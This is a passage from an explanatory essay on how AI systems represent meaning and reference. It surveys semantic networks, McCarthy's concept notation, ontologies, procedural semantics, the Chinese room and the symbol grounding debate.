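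The constraint also assumes that the world has objective divisions for words to follow, which Putnam dismissed as "spooky". Even people who accept such divisions in physics may doubt that there is one for every word a program needs. The two IAU definitions of "planet" came eight days apart. The draft allowed a planet to orbit any star and would have kept Pluto, while the final version required an orbit around the Sun and excluded Pluto. Astronomers already knew that Pluto was round and shared its region of space with many other bodies when they settled the definition by a vote.

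## How have symbolic systems represented meaning as well as reference?

A program can draw false conclusions even if every symbol in it stands for the right object. Suppose Pat knows Mike's telephone number, and Mary shares Mike's telephone. Mary's number is then Mike's number, so a program that swaps equals for equals will conclude that Pat knows Mary's number. But Pat may not know that Mary uses that telephone. The program goes wrong because "knows" creates an opaque context, and the program represents only the number, not the different ways someone might think of it.

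AI researchers have tried since the 1970s to represent meaning as well as reference. Their proposals are easiest to compare by the inferences each one blocks or allows.

### The links of a semantic network

Many early AI programs stored knowledge in semantic networks, in which labelled links join nodes. A node for John might have a HEIGHT link to "6 feet" and an OCCUPATION link to "scientist". Woods (1975), in *What's in a Link*, pointed out that designers of these networks seldom stated what the links meant. Suppose a node has one link to TELEPHONE and another to BLACK. It could stand for the concept of a black telephone, or it could state that all telephones are black, or that only some are. People reading the diagram choose a sensible interpretation without noticing, but a program needs a rule for choosing one.

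Woods showed the difficulty with three sentences about John. "John's height is 6 feet" needs only a value at the end of the HEIGHT link. "John's height is greater than 6 feet" supplies no value, so the link has to lead to a condition that the height meets. "John's height is greater than Sue's" is harder because the condition involves a second unknown height. Woods solved this by creating one node for John's height, whatever it turns out to be, and another for Sue's, and storing the relation "greater than" between them. The nodes stay distinct even if John and Sue prove to be equally tall.

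The network must also separate what defines a node from other facts about it. The first node is defined as John's height, and its being greater than Sue's height is an ordinary fact. Without this separation, correcting a mistake about Sue's height could change what the node for John's height stands for.

In Frege's example, the network likewise needs one node for the morning star, another for the evening star, and a statement that both denote one object. A program that merged the nodes would reduce the astronomers' discovery to the trivial statement that an object is itself. Woods added a requirement that philosophers could ignore. A computer's representation of an intension must be finite, even though the intension may be an infinite function from possible worlds to extensions.

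Even a word that can be defined in terms of others may need its own place in the network. Woods discussed a program by Robert Lindsay that stored families as parents with their children and worked out uncles from these records. When someone entered "Harry is John's uncle", the program had no way to determine whether to record Harry as a brother of John's father or of John's mother. Woods concluded that a program must be able to store "uncle" directly, although it can often work out uncles from simpler relations.

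### Separate terms for concepts

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, solved the telephone problem without changing the rules of logic. McCarthy (1979), in *First Order Theories of Individual Concepts and Propositions*, treated concepts as objects that have names of their own. A small initial letter marks an expression for a thing, and a capital marks an expression for a concept:

| Expression | What it stands for |
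|---|---|
| *mike* | Mike |
| *Mike* | the concept of Mike |
| *telephone(mike)* | the telephone number itself |
| *Telephone(Mike)* | the concept of Mike's telephone number |
| *denot(X)* | the thing that *X* is a concept of |
| *Know(Pat, X)* | the proposition that Pat knows the value of *X* |

Without the capitals, the faulty argument runs as follows:

1. *knows(pat, telephone(mike))*
2. *telephone(mike) = telephone(mary)*
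3. Therefore, *knows(pat, telephone(mary))*.

Step 3 is a correct use of the rule that equals can replace equals, so anyone who accepts the first two lines in this notation must accept the third. In McCarthy's notation, the premises become:

1. *true(Know(Pat, Telephone(Mike)))*
2. *denot(Telephone(Mike)) = denot(Telephone(Mary))*

To conclude that Pat knows Mary's number, the program would need to replace *Telephone(Mike)* with *Telephone(Mary)* in the first line. It could do so if the two concepts were equal, but the second line means only that they are concepts of the same number, so the program cannot draw the conclusion.

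Dialling works differently, because a person dials the number, not the concept of it. We can write "Pat dialled Mike's number" as *dialled(pat, telephone(mike))*. Since *telephone(mike)* equals *telephone(mary)*, it correctly follows that Pat dialled Mary's number. On Frege's account, the phrase "Mike's number" refers to the number after "dialled" and to the phrase's usual sense after "knows". McCarthy uses separate terms for the number and the concept, so each term has a single denotation and the formal language contains no opaque contexts.

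Other substitutions are still allowed. If Pat knows Mike's number and Pat is the tenant upstairs, then the tenant upstairs knows Mike's number, because an axiom makes the truth of *Know* depend on who the knower is, not on how anyone describes them. And if Pat learns that Mike and Mary have the same number, suitable axioms about knowledge can imply that Pat knows Mary's number too.

The notation also separates two readings of a single English sentence. McCarthy's example, written when astronomers counted nine planets (it also works with today's eight), is "Kepler knew that the number of planets is composite". A composite number has factors other than 1 and itself. On the first reading, the sentence is true, because Kepler knew that nine is composite and nine is the number of planets. On the second, it is false, because he did not know how many planets there are. He thought there were six,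 which is also composite, so any belief he had that the number of planets is composite was right only by luck. To write the first reading, McCarthy adds a function that takes a number to a standard concept of it, roughly the one a person has by knowing the numeral.

McCarthy declined to say what a concept is, because the aim was a notation in which programs could reason about what someone knows. A reader who is nervous about this "will have to remain nervous". McCarthy also left open how finely to distinguish concepts, for instance whether the double negation of a proposition is the same proposition. A programmer who uses the notation still has to settle this question of hyperintensional differences.

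### A network that contains only intensions

Maida and Shapiro (1982), in *Intensional Concepts in Propositional Semantic Networks*, went further than Woods and held that every node stands for an intension. Their network models what a thinker believes, so it has a node for each concept the thinker has and no nodes for the planets or telephone numbers themselves. A network can therefore include unicorns without implying that unicorns exist. It represents extensions only through propositions that two concepts pick out the same thing.

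Maida and Shapiro add two people to McCarthy's example. Pat knows Mike's number, Ed dials Mike's number, and Tony correctly believes that Mike's number is the same as Mary's. The program should infer that Ed dials Mary's number, but not that Pat knows Mary's number or that Tony knows either number. If the program is later told that Tony knows one of the numbers, it should infer that he knows the other, because he is aware that they are the same.

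No two nodes in this network are equal, so the program needs a rule for each kind of case where it can safely swap one for another. *McCarthy’s Telephone Number Problem*, a slide from the University at Buffalo, gives such a rule in SNePS, a semantic-network system. The rule applies to relations listed as "transparent", which include "dial" but not "know". If a transparent relation *R* holds between *a* and *x*, and *x* and *y* have the same extension, then *R* also holds between *a* and *y*.

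McCarthy's logic allows substitution everywhere, and the programmer prevents errors by choosing the right kind of term. Maida and Shapiro's network allows no substitution until the programmer adds a rule. Writing a small letter by mistake in McCarthy's notation may lead to a false conclusion, while forgetting to list a relation as transparent in the network only loses some true ones. The second mistake is usually safer for a program that acts on its conclusions.

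The network can also represent a question that nobody has answered. "John knows whether he is taller than Bill" can be restated as two possibilities, that he is taller and believes he is, or that he isn't and believes he isn't. But "John wondered whether he is taller than Bill" can't be split into wanting to know that he is taller or wanting to know that he isn't. Maida and Shapiro give the truth value its own node, separate from the nodes for truth and falsity, so that the network can represent John's curiosity about it.

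One weakness of Maida and Shapiro's system is that if Pat knows Mike's number, the program treats Pat as knowing everything else it has recorded about that number, except statements of shared extension. It would therefore credit Pat with knowing that Ed dials the number. Maida and Shapiro admit that such assumptions can be mistaken and suggest that people may make similar errors. They also give no formal semantics, because a node's meaning in their network depends on everything connected to it and changes with each new fact.

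### Intended models of an ontology

The nodes of these networks keep intensions separate but don't define them. Nicola Guarino defined them for ontologies, which are sets of axioms that restrict how a program's vocabulary can be interpreted. An AI textbook had defined a conceptualization, the view of the world behind such axioms, as a set of objects and the relations among them. Guarino (1998), in *Formal Ontology and Information Systems*, objected that these relations describe only a single arrangement of the objects. If "above" is just the set of pairs of blocks that are now one above the other, moving a block changes the meaning of "above".

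Guarino therefore used functions from possible worlds, as Carnap's successors had:

- A **conceptual relation** is a function that takes each world in a set *W* to an ordinary relation on a domain *D*.
- A **conceptualization** consists of *D*, *W* and a set of conceptual relations.
- An **ontological commitment** assigns an object to each name in a language and a conceptual relation to each predicate.
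- An **intended model** is a model in which the names stand for the assigned objects and in which some one world supplies the extensions of all the predicates.
- An **ontology** is a set of axioms whose models approximate the intended models.

The fourth definition requires a single world because extensions taken from different worlds might contradict each other. If the extension of "on" came from a world where block *b* sits on *a*, and the extension of "has nothing on it" came from a world where *a* is uncovered, then *a* would be both covered and uncovered. Guarino got this wrong in the first published version and later corrected it.

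Axioms usually allow some unintended models too. Guarino's more surprising claim is that even the exact set of intended models does not determine what the vocabulary means. Two blocks are enough to show this. The table gives the extensions of "on" and "under" in three worlds:

| World | "on" | "under" |
|---|---|---|
| *w*₁: *a* rests on *b* | {(*a*, *b*)} | {(*b*, *a*)} |
| *w*₂: *b* rests on *a* | {(*b*, *a*)} | {(*a*, *b*)} |
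| *w*₃: neither rests on the other | { } | { } |

There are sixteen possible two-place relations on two blocks. The axiom "if *x* is on *y*, then *y* is not on *x*" excludes thirteen of them and leaves the three in the "on" column, so for two blocks this one axiom captures exactly the intended models. But the "under" column contains the same three relations in a different order. The axiom and the set of models would therefore be the same if "on" meant "under", because the set contains the extensions the word can have but does not show which world each one belongs to.

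This matters when systems exchange information. Guarino says that two systems with a common vocabulary can agree only if their sets of intended models overlap. The blocks example shows that overlap is not enough. One robot might use "on" to mean on and another might use it to mean under, with the same axiom and the same intended models. If the first asked for *a* on *b*, the second would put *b* on *a*.

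Guarino describes a way to close this gap by adding the blocks' locations to the domain, along with a relation "at". Each model then shows where every block is, so a reader can tell which world it describes and whether "on" picks out the upper block or the lower. But the reader must already know that "at" records where the blocks are. If "at" and "on" both swapped their extensions between *w*₁ and *w*₂, the set of models would again be the same. Locations can therefore help a person who understands one word to work out another, but they do not give a program the meaning of its first word.

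A designer could also use a logic with operators for necessity, or treat possible worlds as objects that the axioms can mention. Both options make the ontology harder to write and slow down programs that reason with it. Guarino therefore expected detailed ontologies, which people consult to settle what a term means, to coexist with coarse ones, which programs use while running and whose users already agree on what the terms mean.

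### Neuhaus's objections

Neuhaus, in *On the Definition of ‘Ontology’*, raised six objections to this account as Guarino, Daniel Oberle and Steffen Staab stated it in 2009. One concerns the requirement that an ontology's models approximate the intended ones "as well as possible". If someone adds a missing axiom, the new version approximates them better, so by this requirement the old version was never an ontology, and almost nothing that people call an ontology would qualify. Neuhaus adds that Guarino's 1998 definition lacks this requirement, which is true of the final definition, though the paper's discussion does say "as best as possible". In either case the repair is easy, since approximation can come in degrees.

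A second objection does apply to the 1998 account, because it too gives all the intended models one domain. Neuhaus imagines an ontology of subway systems whose domain contains every possible passenger, train and station, and supposes that there are 314,159,265,359 of them. "There are exactly 314,159,265,359 things" is then true in every intended model, so a faithful ontology ought to imply it, but no designer of a subway ontology intends to claim that. Guarino's account could avoid the problem by letting the domain vary from model to model, though it would lose some simplicity.

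The third technical objection concerns the Web Ontology Language (OWL), which people use to write most ontologies. A model of an OWL ontology has two domains and seven interpretation functions, so it is a different kind of structure from the first-order models in the definition. Read literally, the definition gives OWL no intended models. A contradictory OWL ontology, which also has no models, would then match perfectly and count as the best one. Neuhaus considers writing a separate OWL version of the definitions, but objects that a conceptualization is supposed to be independent of any language. One could instead translate the OWL axioms into first-order logic, which is possible for most of OWL, and then compare the models.

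Neuhaus's other objections are about minds. Guarino and colleagues say that conceptualizations are typically in people's minds, but nobody's mind contains every state a subway could be in. Neuhaus knows that aspens and birches are different kinds of deciduous trees with white bark, but he cannot tell them apart. If his concept of an aspen were a function from situations to sets of trees, he could tell which trees in front of him were aspens. Someone might reply that he has the function and is merely unsure which situation he is in. Neuhaus answers that studying the shapes of the leaves would change his concept, but not the set of aspens in each situation. Also, no one person understands everything in the Gene Ontology, a large vocabulary for biology, because many specialists wrote it.

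These are good reasons not to identify the function with anything in a person's head, but weaker objections to using it as a standard. Lewis had already separated the abstract description of a language from the psychological and social facts that make it somebody's language. Neuhaus can use "aspen" with its ordinary meaning because botanists can tell which trees it applies to, and a designer can hold a program to the botanists' standard. Guarino's definitions do not explain how a person or a program comes to follow one function rather than another.

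### Meaning as a procedure

A function from worlds to extensions gives the correct answer in each case but not a way to find it. Woods thought this left out something essential. Philosophers explained the truth of complex sentences through the truth of simple ones, but rarely explained what makes a simple sentence such as "snow is white" true. Anyone who understands the sentence must have a finite, stored way to decide whether it holds in a given situation. Woods therefore proposed procedural semantics, in which a procedure specifies a sentence's truth conditions.

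Such a procedure may return "true", "false" or neither, and it may be impossible to run. A procedure that checks whether Caesar crossed the Rubicon by watching the river would have had to start in 49 BC, so a program has to reason about what the procedure would have returned. Procedures are attractive because a machine can carry them out, which ties symbols to physical events and not only to more symbols.

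Two logicians developed the idea into theories of sense. Tichý took meanings to be procedures, which he called constructions, and allowed that a construction may produce no object. Yiannis Moschovakis proposed in the 1990s that an expression's sense is an algorithm and its reference is the value the algorithm computes.

Tichý's account rules out a faulty inference that possible worlds cannot. If a child is calculating 7 + 9, it does not follow that the child is calculating 16, even though 7 + 9 is 16 in every possible world. Tichý takes "is calculating" to relate the child to the procedure, so it makes no difference that another expression gives the same result. Similarly, a person can test whether a number is divisible by nine by dividing it or by adding up its digits and testing the sum. Both tests give the same answer for every number, but someone can know one without knowing the other.

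An algorithm can also fail to produce a value. Moschovakis applied this to the liar sentence, "This sentence is false". To find out whether it is true, one must first find out whether it is false, which leads back to whether it is true, and so on forever. The sentence has a sense because there is an algorithm to follow, but it has no truth value because the algorithm never finishes.

Procedural theories need a rule for when two descriptions give the same procedure. Two programs that differ only in their variable names surely describe the same procedure, but it is less clear whether "7 + 9" and "9 + 7" do. A very strict rule would leave hardly any synonyms, while a very loose one would again give "7 + 9" and "16" the same meaning.

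### A logic for robots that know what they know

In *Strong-AI Autoepistemic Robots Build on Intensional First Order Logic*, the logician Zoran Majkić (2022) combines several of these ideas in a design for robots. The design interprets each formula in two steps. A function *I* maps the formula to a concept, and a function *h* maps the concept to its extension. *I* is fixed, so a formula always expresses the same concept, but *h* changes from world to world and, as a robot learns, from moment to moment. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" could thus express two concepts with the same extension today. *h* serves the same purpose as McCarthy's *denot*, but it applies to properties as well as to individual concepts and propositions.

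An abstraction operator, written here with angle brackets, turns a sentence into a term. "Marco thinks that Zoran runs" becomes *thinks(Marco, ⟨runs(Zoran)⟩)*, and a robot that sees blue can record *Know(me, ⟨see(me, blue)⟩)*. Here "me" names the program that coordinates all the others. Three axioms govern *Know*:

- If the robot knows something, it is true.
- If the robot knows something, it knows that it knows it.
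- If the robot knows *p* and knows that *p* implies *q*, it knows *q*.

The main example is a robot that searches surveillance video for clips in which a person walked from the couches to the dining room table. The robot parses the request into a formula, and a recognition program finds the clips. The robot can then report that it knows it has found them.

Later papers extend the logic. *Neuro-Symbolic Strong-AI Robots with Closed Knowledge Assumption* (Majkić, 2026) adds the truth values "unknown" and "inconsistent" to "true" and "false", so that a robot can store conflicting reports without being able to infer every sentence from them. The liar sentence has the value "inconsistent" in this system. *Probabilistic Extension of Neuro-Symbolic AGI Robots based on Belnap's Many-sorted Intensional FOL* (Majkić, 2026) adds probabilities for sentences whose truth value is unknown.

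The second of these papers also says that the design avoids logical omniscience, the unrealistic assumption that anyone who knows something knows all its consequences. A robot may know that a triangle is equilateral without yet knowing that it is equiangular, because these are different concepts and getting from one to the other takes an inference. This improves on standard logics of knowledge, in which a reasoner automatically knows every logical truth. But under the third axiom, a robot that knows both that the triangle is equilateral and that equilateral triangles are equiangular still counts as knowing that the triangle is equiangular, whether or not it has had time to draw that conclusion. The design needs to treat the axiom as an instruction to perform an inference, which is how Majkić sometimes describes it.

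Majkić has produced definitions, axioms and example derivations. In the video example, other researchers' programs recognise the people, the furniture and relations such as "from" and "to". The design assumes that the robot starts with the right mapping from its formulas to concepts and with a parser that turns English into formulas. The paper on four truth values leaves implementing symbol grounding, the connection between symbols and what they stand for, to future work. The logic therefore shows how a robot could reason with intensions once it has them, but there is no evidence yet that it makes a robot more reliable.

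### RDF, OWL and databases

The Resource Description Framework (RDF), a widely used web standard, already uses a modest version of the two-step idea. RDF stores facts as triples, such as "Ana – wrote – letter 1". Wikidata, the source of Allen's test cases, publishes its facts in this form. In RDF, the word "wrote" first stands for a property, which is an object in the domain. A separate function then gives the set of pairs that the property relates. Two properties can therefore have the same extension and still be distinct.

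Suppose that in a small archive everyone who wrote a letter also signed it, and nobody signed a letter they had not written. "Wrote" and "signed" then relate the same pairs. If a librarian adds the triple "signed – is a – legal term", it does not follow that "wrote" is a legal term. RDF allows the two properties to differ but does not explain how their meanings differ, because each interpretation describes one situation and does not specify what "signed" would relate in another. Since RDF treats a property as an object, the property can also appear in its own extension, which standard set theory would not allow if the property were a set of pairs.

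OWL is more extensional. In its usual semantics, a class name stands directly for a set of individuals and a property name for a set of pairs. If an ontology states that creatures with hearts and creatures with kidneys are equivalent classes, a program can swap the two names in any logical statement without error, because OWL has no operator for belief or necessity and so cannot express the sentences in which the swap would fail. OWL's designers knew about this limitation, and the official documentation illustrates it with the US president and the principal resident of the White House, who are the same person although the concepts differ.

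The two standards strike different balances between the conclusions they allow and the work needed to find them. Suppose that only people write things and that every person is an agent. RDF Schema, which adds classes to RDF, lets a program infer that Ana, who wrote a letter, is a person and therefore an agent. It does not let the program infer the general statement that only agents write things, even though this follows from the two assumptions. Because RDF Schema leaves out such general conclusions, a program can find the conclusions it does allow by applying a short list of rules until nothing new appears.

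In OWL the general statement does follow, because it is true in every model of the two premises. Engineers want such conclusions because they let a program work out a whole hierarchy of classes from definitions. In the standard version, OWL 2 DL, a program can always decide whether a conclusion follows, but in the worst case the time it needs grows faster than exponentially with the size of the ontology. In the unrestricted version, which treats classes as objects as RDF does, no program can decide every case. Engineers with very large vocabularies often use a restricted version, OWL 2 EL, in which the time grows only polynomially.

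Databases take the extensional approach furthest. A table is a set of rows, and a query returns whichever rows satisfy it now. If the query for creatures with hearts and the query for creatures with kidneys return the same animals, the answers don't show whether this is a coincidence or a matter of definition. A query does have something like an intension, which is the function from every possible state of the database to an answer. Software that speeds up queries relies on this function when it replaces one query with an equivalent one. Running a query on the current tables is usually fast, but no program can always decide whether two queries with the full power of first-order logic would return the same answer on every possible database. McCarthy noticed a similar limit in 1979. If logically equivalent expressions always stand for the same concept, then no program can always tell whether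 two expressions stand for the same concept once the language includes "all" and "some".

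## What would connect a machine's symbols to the world?

McCarthy's notation lets a program distinguish a telephone number from the concept of that number, but the programmer decides that the symbol *telephone* refers to telephones. Majkić's robot also starts with a mapping from formulas to concepts that somebody has supplied. A program that has to connect its symbols to the world on its own needs more than rules for manipulating them by their form, and some philosophers think no program can ever make that connection.

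### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, considered a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could answer that he did not because it had stored information about restaurants. Enthusiasts concluded that it understood the story.

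Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined doing such a program's work by hand. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which characters to hand out in response to which others, identifying them only by shape. He doesn't know that one batch is a story about a hamburger, another is a list of questions, and the characters he hands out are answers. With good enough rules, his answers would match a native speaker's, but he still would not know what the story was about.

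The target is "strong AI", the view that running the right program is enough for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the argument in three lines:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
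3. Therefore, strong AI is false.

Searle also concluded more broadly that manipulating symbols by form alone cannot give them meaning. He still thought machines could think, because he considered brains to be machines. He held that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain would think too, but not merely because it ran a program.

Many critics reply that the man is only one part of a system that includes the rules and the scratch paper, and that the whole system may understand Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for "hamburger".

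The philosopher David Cole objects that the program might create a second mind. If someone asks the room in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers will not be Searle's. So if anyone in the room understands Chinese, it isn't Searle, and we can't infer from his ignorance whether anyone does. This seems right, although it leaves open whether there is a second mind.

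Others concede that the room understands nothing and propose putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle replies that some characters would now come from the camera and others would drive the motors, but he would still only be matching shapes. Jerry Fodor, who helped develop the computational theory of mind, objects that even if a man shuffling characters inside a robot's head is the wrong causal link between symbols and the world, other links might be right.

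### Harnad's dictionary and the zebra

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad accepted Searle's argument against pure symbol systems and tried to work out what they lacked. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asks how anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it by relying on knowledge of the world, much as code-breakers do when they recover ancient languages. Someone with no first language would go from one meaningless string of characters to another, which Harnad calls a "merry-go-round".

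A purely symbolic program is in the second position. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how its symbols could have meaning that doesn't depend on the people who interpret them. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still teaches the problem, and treats ordinary text as ungrounded too. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Searle aimed his argument at neural networks as well as symbolic programs, whereas Harnad thought networks could be part of the solution.

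Harnad also blamed the lack of grounding for a practical problem. A program might answer questions about a scene sensibly for a while, then turn out not to "know" that a telephone still exists after someone hangs up and leaves the room. The programmer can add that fact, but another gap will appear. Harnad's explanation is an early version of the claim that grounded meaning makes AI more robust, but he offered no experiment to support it. A camera would not obviously help with the telephone, since it can't show a room it is no longer in.

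The proposed solution builds symbols from the senses upwards:

1. **Iconic representations.** A horse casts a shape on the retina or the camera's sensor, and the system keeps an analogue copy. By superimposing copies, it can judge how alike two views are.
2. **Category detectors.** Views of horses blend into views of mules and donkeys, so the copies alone don't show which animals are horses. The system needs a detector that keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from whatever it might confuse with them. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these features from examples and feedback.
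3. **Names.** The system attaches "horse" to whatever the detector accepts. At this stage "horse" is only a label, because the system cannot yet combine it with others to state anything.
4. **Composition.** Given grounded names for horses and stripes, the system can define "zebra" as "horse" and "stripes". It could then recognise a zebra the first time it saw one.

The second step gives the symbol a condition for applying it, not just a list of examples. In this respect a detector resembles an intension, and *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) describes a word's meaning as something like "a rule for picking out its referent". But the condition may not be the one people intended. Harnad says the features resolve confusions only provisionally, among the alternatives the network has encountered. A network that has encountered no unicorns may have learned either "horse"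 or "horse or unicorn", the two dictionary entries that divided Carnap's linguists.

Symbols defined by combining other symbols inherit such faults. Suppose "zebra" is defined as "horse and stripes". A zebra is not a horse, so an accurate horse detector would reject zebras, and the definition would apply to nothing. A looser detector would accept zebras, but it might also accept a horse in a striped blanket. The definition works only if the horse detector is loose in roughly the right way, and nothing in the definition ensures that.

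### How many words need grounding?

A system that can define new symbols from grounded ones may need to ground only a few directly. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé, Harnad and colleagues (2014) used four English dictionaries to find out how few.

They treated each dictionary as a network with an arrow from every defining word to the word it helps to define. Suppose that a tiny dictionary has six entries:

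- big: not small
- small: not big
- animal: a creature
- creature: an animal
- horse: a big animal
- pony: a small horse

No definition uses "pony", so we can remove it. After that, no remaining definition uses "horse", so we can remove that too. Each of the four words left helps define another, and the researchers call these four the kernel. Anyone who knows the kernel can learn the other words by reading definitions in the right order. But it is enough to know one word from each pair that define each other. "Big" and "small" are one pair and "animal" and "creature" are the other, so someone who knows "big" and "animal" can learn the other four words.

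In general, a set of words is enough if and only if it contains at least one word from every circle of definitions. Finding the smallest such set is easy for six words but can take impractically long for a large network. The researchers found a smallest set for each of the two smaller dictionaries. For the two larger ones, several days of computation gave sets nearly as small as possible.

| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set |
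|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | about 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | about 1,396 |

The smallest sets contain between 1.3 and 1.5 per cent of the words analysed. The publishers of the Cambridge and Longman learners' dictionaries intended to define everything with about 2,000 familiar words. They didn't quite keep to this, but a much smaller vocabulary would have been enough in principle. Each dictionary has a vast number of equally small sets, just as the six-word dictionary has four.

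The researchers simplified a good deal to get these numbers, using only the first meaning of each word, leaving out words such as "not" and "if", and treating each definition as an unordered collection of words. A definition made up of the right words may also be too vague to pick out the right things. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues therefore say that such a set of words would be enough in principle, but not necessarily in practice.

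The words in these sets are also not always easy to ground through the senses. Each smallest set contains words from the kernel's large central part, the core, and from around its edge, with core words making up between 51 and 84 per cent. Core words are more common and people learn them earlier, but they are on average less concrete than those at the edge. It is fairly clear how a camera could help a system learn "horse", but less clear how it could help with an abstract word. An engineer might do better to ground a larger set of concrete words than the smallest set that the network of definitions allows.

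### Can a designer supply the meaning?

Harnad's network learns "horse" because somebody tells it which pictures show horses. Taddeo and Floridi (2005), in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, regard this as cheating. They hold that a system has solved the problem only if it works out the meanings of its symbols for itself, from scratch, and so they lay down a "zero semantical commitment condition":

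- The designer may not build any meanings into the system.
- Nobody who already understands the symbols may supply meanings from outside.
- The system may have other resources of its own, such as sensors, memory and learning rules.

Taddeo and Floridi test Harnad's proposal by imagining a robot called PERC, which has a camera and a neural network, and asking where it could get a category like "quadruped animal". If people train the network on labelled examples, the labels already contain the category. If the network looks for patterns without labels, its designers still build in biases about what counts as a pattern, and someone has to check that the patterns make sense. In both cases, the robot depends on meanings that people already have. Taddeo and Floridi reviewed eight proposals, including Harnad's, and concluded that all of them broke the condition that a machine's meanings must not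 be built in or supplied from outside.

The Belgian researcher Luc Steels came closer to connecting a machine's symbols to the world with robots that develop their own vocabulary. In a typical game, two robots look at the same few coloured objects. One chooses an object, finds a colour category that distinguishes it from the others, and says a word for that category. The second robot points to the object that best fits its own category for that word. If it points to the right object, both robots strengthen the link they used between word and category, and weaken competing links. If not, the first robot points to the correct object and both adjust. A robot without a suitable word or category creates one. After many games, the robots share words and colour categories that no programmer wrote.

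Steels declared in 2008 that researchers had made enough progress to say that "the symbol grounding problem has been solved". His robots had bodies and sensors, used symbols to communicate about the objects around them, and acted without human intervention once an experiment began. Nobody labelled colours for them, so the experiments avoid the main objection to PERC.

Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, is not convinced that Steels's robots ground their symbols. The robots adjust their words to improve "communicative success", but the programmers decided what would count as success. Müller asks for whom it is a success, and adds that a model of a process need not produce what the process does, just as a model of lactation produces no milk. Floridi had rejected other robots because something built into them marked certain outcomes as better, and Steels's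 robots fail by the same standard.

Taddeo and Floridi offered their own solution in 2007. A robot's symbols would get their first meanings from the internal states that go with its actions, such as following a wall, without any goal set by the designer. Müller replies that a robot without a goal can't succeed or fail at anything, so its symbols can't be right or wrong, and it is no better off than a sunflower that turns towards the sun. If the robot does have a goal, he argues, that goal came from somewhere, which breaks the condition that no goal be set for it.

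Humans would probably fail the condition too. Babies are born with senses and brains that favour some patterns over others, and people who already speak the language teach them words. If such help prevented symbols from having meaning, nobody's words would mean anything. Taddeo and Floridi could answer that they are asking how meaning arises where there was none before. That is a reasonable question about evolution, but a robot can learn words from us even if nobody has answered it.

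*Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) calls Harnad's symbol grounding problem ill-posed, because it starts with symbols that someone has designed and then requires connecting them to the world. Steels's robots have no such symbols, since their words and categories develop together.

Robustness depends less on who supplied a category than on whether the system applies it correctly later. Steels's feedback rewards robots for agreeing about the objects in front of them. If two robots both used brightness where we would use colour, they could communicate perfectly and then fail when a light went out.

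### When the link lies partly outside the system

All these proposals connect a symbol to something the system can detect. But people often use words for things they cannot reliably recognise. Harnad mentions an example from the American philosopher Saul Kripke. People may first have used "gold" for a shiny yellow metal, and then found that some shiny yellow lumps were fool's gold. They concluded that their way of recognising gold was faulty, not that fool's gold was a kind of gold, and they looked for a better way.

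Kripke's theory is easiest to see with names. Many people know only one thing about Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose he stole the proof from an unknown man called Schmidt. The description these people associate with "Gödel" would then fit Schmidt, but the name would still refer to Gödel. Kripke explains that somebody first gave Gödel the name, and other people picked it up from one another, each intending to use it for the same person. This causal chain leads back to Gödel whatever later speakers believe about him. A machine that could join such a chain might refer to Gödel without a detector for him, though whether it could have the necessary intention is open to dispute.

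Putnam made a similar case about substances in 1975. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is XYZ, a different compound that looks and tastes the same as H₂O. In 1750 no one on either planet could tell the two apart. A speaker on Earth and a counterpart on Twin Earth would have the same experiences and say "water" on the same kinds of occasion. But Putnam held that the word applies to H₂O when the Earth speaker uses it and to XYZ when the counterpart does. What happens inside the speakers therefore does not settle the word's extension.

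On this view, the intension of "water" depends on which world is actual. To know what the word applies to in another possible world, we first have to find out what the liquid in our rivers is, and nobody could have discovered that by asking speakers in 1750.

The theory also changes how to interpret a test of Carnap's robot. If the robot answered "yes" to both water and XYZ, Carnap's method would include both in the intension of its word "water". On Putnam's view, a robot that had learned the word on Earth would be wrong about XYZ. Engineers usually talk as Putnam does. When a gold detector accepts fool's gold, they say it is faulty, not that its concept of gold includes fool's gold.

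Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) applies such theories to neural networks. In their example, a program called SmartCredit gives a bank customer, Lucie, a score of 550, and the bank refuses her a mortgage. Lucie asks what makes 550 a judgement of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's weighted connections, about 150,000 of them, but these don't answer her question. The same initial network, trained on other data, might have predicted people's favourite films. Cappelen and Dever therefore look outside the network for what gives the score its meaning, partly in the network's causal history. They argue that philosophers need to adapt their theories, which were designed for human speakers.

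SmartCredit's history doesn't fully settle what its output represents. The system was trained on millions of old cases to match the scores that human assessors had given. Its output could therefore represent a person's creditworthiness or the score an assessor would have given. These differ wherever the assessors were mistaken or prejudiced, so Lucie has good reason to care which one the bank is using.

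### How a symbol can be wrong

Any theory that ties symbols to their causes has to explain error, because a symbol that cannot misrepresent can hardly represent anything. If a symbol stands for whatever triggers it, and a cow on a dark night triggers a horse detector, then the detector's symbol stands for cows on dark nights as well as horses, and its response to the cow was not an error.

Teleosemantics, a theory developed by Ruth Millikan, Fred Dretske and others, explains error by reference to functions. A heart's function is to pump blood, because pumping blood is how hearts helped earlier animals survive and reproduce. A stopped heart still has this function but fails to perform it. In the same way, a signal in a rabbit's brain can mean "a predator is near" because the signal helped earlier rabbits respond to predators. It keeps this meaning even if most of the alarms are false.

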